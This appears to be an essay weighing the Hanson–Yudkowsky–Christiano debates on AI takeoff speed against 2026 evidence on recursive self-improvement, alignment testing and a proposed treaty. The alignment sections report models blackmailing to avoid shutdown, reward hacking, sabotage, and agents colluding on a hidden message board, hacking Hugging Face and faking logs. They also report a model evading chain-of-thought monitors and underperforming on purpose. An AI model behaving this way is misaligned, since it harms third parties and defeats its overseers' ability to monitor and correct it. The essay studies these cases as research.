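Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of gears, which helped people invent the steam engine, which helped them invent the railway. Hanson thought a mind's abilities came mostly from a vast number of small pieces of knowledge and skill, too many for any one project to produce. Even the leading project would have to buy or copy most of them, and its rivals would improve almost as fast. His test case was Douglas Engelbart,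 the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else.

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", part of the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Yudkowsky replied that better tools had left Engelbart's brain as it was, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve the program that was making the improvements. He also pointed out that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and similar in design, but humans have been to the Moon. A modest improvement in the design of a mind might therefore bring an enormous gain in power, and one project might find that improvement first.

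Hanson thought emulations of human brains might make the world economy double every month or even every week, instead of about every 15 years. Growth that fast would also leave people little time to correct mistakes. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would end up far ahead of the others.

AI then arrived by a route that neither of them had described well.

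| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do an AI's abilities come from? | Many separate pieces of knowledge and skill | Better designs for a mind | Companies trained large networks on enormous amounts of data |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Slightly | Very far | Several companies were within months of one another |
| What does self-improvement do? | Adds to gradual progress, as tools always have | Takes a capable AI to superintelligence | AI sped up research that people still directed |

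Hanson predicted competition better than Yudkowsky did, but he was worse at predicting how AIs would learn. A single network learned translation, law and programming from one training method, without anyone having to assemble the parts. Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple method could produce very general abilities quickly, but he doubted for years that neural networks would be that method. Collier also recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent years there. Neither man's record is much help in predicting what will happen when AI can do AI research without people, because nobody has seen that yet.

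### Ngo and Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in September 2021 in written conversations with the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the exchange with Christiano that November.

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on an elegant theory of self-improvement and had missed how AI would develop. He suggested that Yudkowsky should therefore be less confident in his other theories, including the one that capable AIs will relentlessly pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that his theory was still correct about how an AI would improve after it had become very capable, but that deep learning had produced powerful AI by another route first. Ngo pointed out that the argument then also needed the premise that no other development would make the theory irrelevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

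He took no comfort from it. He thought another surprise was quite likely, but compared expecting one that would save humanity to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball was a 37. But even though surprises can make things worse, someone already almost certain of disaster has much more room to become less pessimistic than more, so doubts about the theory should mostly lower that person's estimate of the risk.

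Nate Soares, who joined the conversation, suggested that a main point of disagreement was whether there would be a fairly long period when AIs were worth studying but not yet dangerous. If there were, people might learn enough from these AIs to align later, dangerous ones.

Christiano expected such a period. He had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years still means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

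Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as evidence that AI can leap ahead. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the leap, and that leaps were less likely in fields where many people were already investing heavily. Yudkowsky was most confident about AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's most brilliant mathematicians. He thought an AI that capable, able to read its own code and test changes on copies of itself, could clearly go on to become superintelligent. He was less sure how far below that level the process could start.

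The two men did find a forecast they disagreed on. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did so in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky's view of the pace, but only by a factor of about two. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores that month, which fits Christiano's picture of close competitors better than one of a single system far ahead. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Christiano, despite his gradualism, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

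### The arithmetic of feedback

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology because they think it will automate AI research. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. How fast this goes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

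Suppose AI's capability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and any number of them will take less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total. If each doubling takes as long as the last, growth is exponential and the total time has no such limit. If good ideas become harder to find and each doubling takes 20% longer, progress slows even though AI is helping.

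| Doublings | Months if each takes 80% as long as the last | Months if each takes the same time | Months if each takes 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 24 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 60 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 240 | 2,240 |
| Any number | under 60 | no limit | no limit |

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the twentieth takes about five days. Nobody could train a model, test it and correct its faults that fast. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the time each cycle of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing always took at least a month per doubling, there would be no such date.

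That would help safety engineers little. With a one-month minimum, the 80% path would reach monthly doublings after about 56 months, and capability would then grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if the doublings took 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, the first ten would take about 35 months and the first hundred about 62, but the total time would have no upper limit.

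AI capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can say exactly what a doubling means. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as test scores or the length of the tasks an AI can finish.

### Whether the loop is already speeding up

AI's share of AI research is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff moved from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write entire files. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, but it used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research is going, because people may still do the parts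 that take longest.

METR's time horizons measure progress more directly, and their doubling time since 2024 is about half the longer-run figure. A single fall doesn't show that doubling times will keep shrinking, and companies were also buying many more chips, which may have contributed to it. In May 2026 METR said its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so the measure is least informative about the most capable systems.

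Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. But according to Williams, METR found that the company's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI itself. That is the strongest sign so far that the loop matters, but it doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating if people stopped adding chips and staff.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to answer this question. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if it would continue without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest calculation, that happens if

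return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as in the middle column of the table. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and past data give about 6.5 for the last term. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so AI that is one point better on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

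Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score makes engineers 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% a point.

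But other plausible assumptions reverse the result. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If so, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has grown faster than the paper assumes, the threshold rises. This is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% estimate is also an average, so it could hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% a point.

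Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper call the calculation very loose in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the loop was probably too weak in the recent past than that it will stay too weak.

### What could stop an acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI made that process instant, training would still take 50 hours, half as long as before. New algorithms may also need more chips before they help, and AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Or AI might become very good at work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but improve much more slowly at everything else.

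Money could overcome some of these limits, because better AI earns more and the earnings buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic loop can combine with the research loop to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth through the economic loop would probably be slower than growth through software alone, because data centres take time to build. A slower pace would favour Hanson's picture and give people more time to correct mistakes.

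At a public debate in June, one of podcaster Liron Shapira's opponents suggested that superintelligence might need more electricity than there is on Earth. Shapira (2026) replied that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so high intelligence doesn't have to use much power. His example shows that the limit isn't permanent, but not how soon engineers could overcome it.

The number of researchers may matter more. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations, whereas a company could run millions of copies of an AI that matched them. But if those copies all had to wait for the same chips, they would achieve much less than one would expect from their number.

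Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki joined other researchers in September to warn that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they urged governments to act. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they accept that chip shortages, work that is hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that earlier in September Pachocki had called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

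Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't, which makes their warning more informative. Forecasts still vary widely. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of 60% or more that an AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that the rate of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. These are different events, since AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

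### Whether small disasters would teach the right lesson

More time helps only if people learn from the failures they survive. Flying became safe partly because investigators could examine each crash, and later aircraft were similar enough for the lessons to apply. An AI failure may have a less obvious cause, and the next system may differ more from the one that failed.

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought people might well get a warning, because an early AI might realize that it could gain from taking over and only later realize that it should hide this. He put the chance of such a gap at more than 50%. But he expected the developers to train away the visible plotting and count that as a success, when the AI might just have learned to hide it.

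He also doubted that deaths would change much. Covid-19 had by then killed some 600,000 Americans, and he thought American institutions had barely changed. Regulators did authorise vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but they were responding to a disaster already under way, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires people to prepare for a worse one before it happens.

People could also learn the wrong lesson. If a criminal used AI to kill thousands, governments might restrict who can use it but ignore how companies train it. If a rival country's AI caused the deaths, governments might race to build a stronger one. How companies and governments respond to the July break-in at Hugging Face will be an early sign of which kind of lesson they draw.

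Slow progress wouldn't help with a failure that nobody could undo. Shapira compared such a failure to a computer virus that spreads much further than its creator intended, and feared that some company would accidentally release a superintelligent version. One of his opponents expected future AIs to work in teams whose messages people and weaker AIs could read, much as managers can read a company's emails. Shapira agreed that this was possible, but argued that a system trying to spread would have a reason not to be readable. Monitoring would therefore have to catch the problem before the system learned to evade detection.

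### What would settle it

Hanson's view would be hard to defend if one company's lead grew from months to years without a matching lead in chips or staff. The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's would be several years in which AI did nearly all AI research but progress continued at its old pace. To check for self-sustaining acceleration, researchers would need to separate AI's contribution to progress from the effect of increased spending. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

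It would also help to know how long companies take to find and fix a serious fault, compared with the time between model generations. A company could keep up with rapid progress if its safety research sped up just as much.

If AI progress accelerates in a self-sustaining way, clear evidence may come late. On the path where each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, AI would have completed about 2.3 doublings after two years, instead of two at a steady pace. Few people could be sure of that difference with today's measures. After four years, AI would have completed about 7.2 doublings instead of four. The difference would then be obvious, but only 12 of the 60 months would be left.

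## Whether training produces the goals its developers intend

Extra time to correct mistakes helps only if the corrections work. Yudkowsky expects training to give AI systems alien goals, and he expects corrections mainly to teach them to behave well while somebody is checking. Optimists such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect feedback to produce systems that behave well enough.

Both predictions are consistent with a chatbot that is helpful nearly all the time. They differ on how a system will behave when it believes nobody is checking, or when it faces a situation unlike any in its training. Researchers can deliberately create such situations, and OpenAI accidentally created one in July 2026.

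### Staged tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Nobody had asked the models to protect themselves, although the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to keep running. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside a test.

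Models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results hard to interpret. The researchers had Opus 4 state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called the scenario a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, never blackmails anyone in this scenario. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the behavior has simply been corrected. Researchers found that patterns they had linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model before it wrote anything. When they switched off the patterns associated with suspecting a test and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

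Switching off part of a network may disturb it in other ways, and Anthropic says only that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on its suspicion that it was being watched. But the experiment partly answers the complaint that Yudkowsky's theory is unfalsifiable. If models often behave well because they think they are being watched, they should behave worse once they stop suspecting it. Researchers can now test this in weak systems, without waiting for one strong enough to take over.

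Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) identifies reward hacking as one source of bad behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by making a program's tests report success without fixing the program. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things nobody had rewarded. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs.

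Ordinary training on human ratings made this model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in its programming work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was an odder remedy, but it worked better. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Optimists can take comfort in how little effort this remedy took. Yudkowsky's side can reply that nobody would have predicted it from theory, because there is no theory of how training works.

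Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deceiving people before they acted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that, across more than 180 test environments, the rate of "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting important information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the trained models also reasoned more often about whether someone was testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because the models suspected a test, not because they had become more honest.

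A staged test can prove that training can produce a certain behaviour, and it lets researchers change one detail at a time to look for the cause. It is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because researchers choose scenarios that are likely to provoke it. Passing every test is also weak evidence against rare failures, even if the model can't recognise a test. A model that fails in 0.3% of cases has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it then handled a million tasks a day, it would fail at about 3,000 of them.

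### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of tasks that test hacking ability. In each, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. When OpenAI ran the test in July 2026, it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

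The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using messages of this kind, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity overloads the system, and staff rebuild it, which happens to erase the messages |
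| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details exposed online and break into the company's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that are still running |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff connect them to the attack |

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI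 never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand an automatic scorer, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They hoped to find information about it in Hugging Face's files. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the strings were obtained, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

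Many agents wrote in their chain of thought, the notes a model makes for itself while it works, that the attack was outside their task. Some asked whether it was ethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in anyway, and one explained that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few refused. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but no agent alerted one.

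Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Others worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of that model had joined the attack. They say they can't rule out that the copies doing the analysis misled them. They also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the explanation of its causes comes from OpenAI.

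### Why both sides claim it

People who share Yudkowsky's view can find much in these reports to support it. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to help strangers. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began because it had trained some agents to work in teams, and agents without the tools for teamwork found ways to cooperate too. This resembles the program that learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests. Two thirds of the sampled agents also showed a broader interest in obtaining passwords or access to shared computing systems, as instrumental convergence would predict.

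Optimists can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test, which is close to what training had rewarded. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped investigate the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also gives a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and the code that graded them, and training then reinforced this habit.

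OpenAI had also run the test without most of the protections it gives its customers. It later found that giving agents the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out both figures itself, after it knew what to look for.

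The incident is stronger evidence that training can produce unintended goals than that it produces hidden ones, because the agents usually wrote down what they were doing and why, and seldom tried to conceal it from people. But the incident weakens the claim that developers will notice and fix problems in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

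### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had judged that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was "very low, but not completely negligible". Companies have an interest in reaching such conclusions, and they choose most of the tests.

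The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. It looked for supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had asked for. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. In some runs, the testers had told Astra that any target not on their list was off limits.

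The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have detected that no real company would be harmed. A model that is better at hacking will also complete more attacks even if it is no more likely to attempt them, so worse goals can't account for the whole increase. Still, a company relying only on OpenAI's tests would have expected the figure to fall.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when this might be unsafe. It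 was also better at finishing difficult tasks.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Her point is close to MIRI's argument about persistence, and it comes from a developer's own experience. However, OpenAI found the fault before the public had access to the model, and it decided not to sell the model, which is what optimists expect developers to do. OpenAI still had to find the cause.

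### AI that corrects AI

Anthropic has some of the best evidence that correction can work, and that AI can do much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model to behave better. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its score, and repeated this process for up to two days.

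To guard against false success, the researchers did not let agents copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and they failed any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test for each kind of behaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

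Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers worked on seven of the problems, each spending up to eight hours on an idea for one of them. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company could afford to let agents make many more attempts.

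In another experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one, which is closer to what people would need to do with superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. The improvement took only about 2,400 training examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

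Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, involved cheating. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. The researchers caught them partly by reading their chains of thought. They say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

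The agents could improve only what the researchers already knew how to measure. Nobody had a test for agents forming a secret society during an exam before some agents formed one. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which OpenAI says its agents' cheating increased. The experiment therefore supports the optimists on known faults in present models, but barely addresses Yudkowsky's worry about unknown ones.

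### What researchers can read inside a model

If developers could read a model's goals directly, they would depend much less on its behaviour to infer them. Yudkowsky assumes in his argument that they can't, because language models are black boxes. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has made the models less opaque.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a set of patterns inside Claude that work a little like the thoughts a person could put into words. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to write that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns were active, even if Claude never wrote them.

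The researchers also showed that Claude uses these patterns to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8" without writing the word "spider", but the pattern for "spider" becomes active while it works out the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". If the pattern had been only a by-product of reasoning that happened elsewhere, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

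Anthropic has used the method to look for misbehaviour. In testing before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's score but instead typed false results into the score file. As it did so, the pattern for "manipulation" became active. In a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when it answered ordinary requests.

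The readable patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. The rest handles grammar, simple facts and other routine work. When researchers deleted the readable patterns, Claude could still write fluently, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. This is encouraging, because a plot against humanity would require that kind of reasoning. But a list of single words falls far short of a full account of a system's goals, and a future system may use concepts for which no word exists.

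It is also easier to confirm a goal than to discover one. The researchers knew that the sabotaging model was a saboteur before they examined it. In 2025, Anthropic set a harder test: it trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data. Outsiders checking a company's model usually have the same limited access.

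Chains of thought are much easier to read than internal patterns, and nearly everything known about the agents' motives in July comes from them. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are less informative than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in them and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without being noticed, it escaped detection, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stresses that these monitoring failures occurred mainly when testers had asked the model to avoid detection.

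According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra also uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without producing text. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the design further, though they didn't think it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor, according to Fortune (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

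This also makes OpenAI's good news about Astra harder to interpret. If the warnings in its simulation came partly from reading chains of thought, a model that wrote less in them would receive fewer warnings even if it behaved no better. Fewer incriminating statements there could mean that the model has fewer bad intentions or that it hides them better. OpenAI itself says developers need ways to check alignment that don't rely on chains of thought.

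### Results that would move each side

The blackmail experiment would be worth repeating on each new generation of models. If more capable models still behaved well when researchers suppressed every sign that they suspected a test, Yudkowsky's prediction would look less plausible. The optimists' prediction would look less plausible if the difference in behavior between models that suspected a test and models that didn't grew with capability.

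Researchers could also test how long corrections last by taking a model that automated researchers had improved, training it for months on long, difficult tasks, and then looking for the old faults in unfamiliar settings. If the faults usually came back, optimists should become much more worried, especially if the faults returned only where monitors couldn't see them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace real incidents to the training that caused them and check whether the company's remedy addresses that cause. GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good first case because its developer already knows something went wrong.

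The most useful test of interpretability would be a larger version of the four-team contest, in which some models had hidden goals of many kinds and investigators didn't know which models those were. If the investigators found nearly all of the goals, including those in models trained to hide them, it would no longer be fair to call these systems black boxes. If a model's internal patterns revealed a lasting aim that nobody had trained into it, and the model acted on that aim only when doing so seemed safe, that would be the clearest support yet for Yudkowsky.

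Yudkowsky could accept good results in all these experiments and still doubt that they would hold for an AI able to defeat humanity. He would then need to explain to the optimists what would make such an AI behave differently, because caution could no longer account for good behaviour in systems that didn't suspect a test.

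## Whether development could be stopped, and at what price

Yudkowsky doesn't think tests on weak systems can show that a superintelligence would be safe, so he wants nobody to build one. But people mean different things by stopping. A company can pause its own training for a few weeks, but that wouldn't show that the world could stop for twenty years. Several companies or countries can slow down together, if each can check that the others are slowing down too. Governments can also ban superintelligence everywhere, either permanently or until somebody knows how to make it safe.

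### The proposed treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier points out that companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. The book's website has a fuller proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer only as an illustration because they aren't experts in international law.

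Their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others worked out a similar plan in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement's first article follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that sign may not build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. The agreement also limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use in training.

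The table shows how quickly Nvidia's H100 chips would reach each limit at full speed, though in practice they would take at least twice as long. The website's draft requires monitoring for clusters of more than about 16 such chips. Post-training is further training of a finished model.

| Operations used in training | Rule above this limit | Time for 16 chips | Time for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
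| 10²² | Inspectors monitor the training | 7 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | No post-training | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | No training at all | 2 years | 3 hours |

In January, Vita-More asked Yudkowsky how he would handle people who built AI despite an agreement. Stellar Moments summarises his answer as a scenario in which the United States and China agree that nobody will build AI, North Korea goes ahead anyway, and the two powers bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they are "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons".

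MIRI's agreement is milder. Signatories don't have to act against countries that haven't signed, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The agreement also relies on ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans.

History gives some reason to doubt the threat of bombing. The United States and China both opposed North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, but neither bombed it, even after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea could retaliate against Seoul, and it now has nuclear weapons too. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Yudkowsky's threat would be credible only if leaders came to fear AI much more than they feared these nuclear programmes.

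North Korea is also a fairly easy case, because it can't make advanced chips, and export controls might stop it long before anyone considered an air strike. The United States or China would be much harder to deal with if either broke the treaty. Both have the necessary engineers and data centres, as well as nuclear weapons. The main deterrent would probably be the risk that the other country would find out and restart its own programme.

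### What inspectors would have to watch

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. Software is easy to copy and ideas spread easily, but only a few factories can make the best chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Because there are so few factories, inspectors could count new chips as they leave and track them to registered data centres. Scher and colleagues propose this to prevent smuggling.

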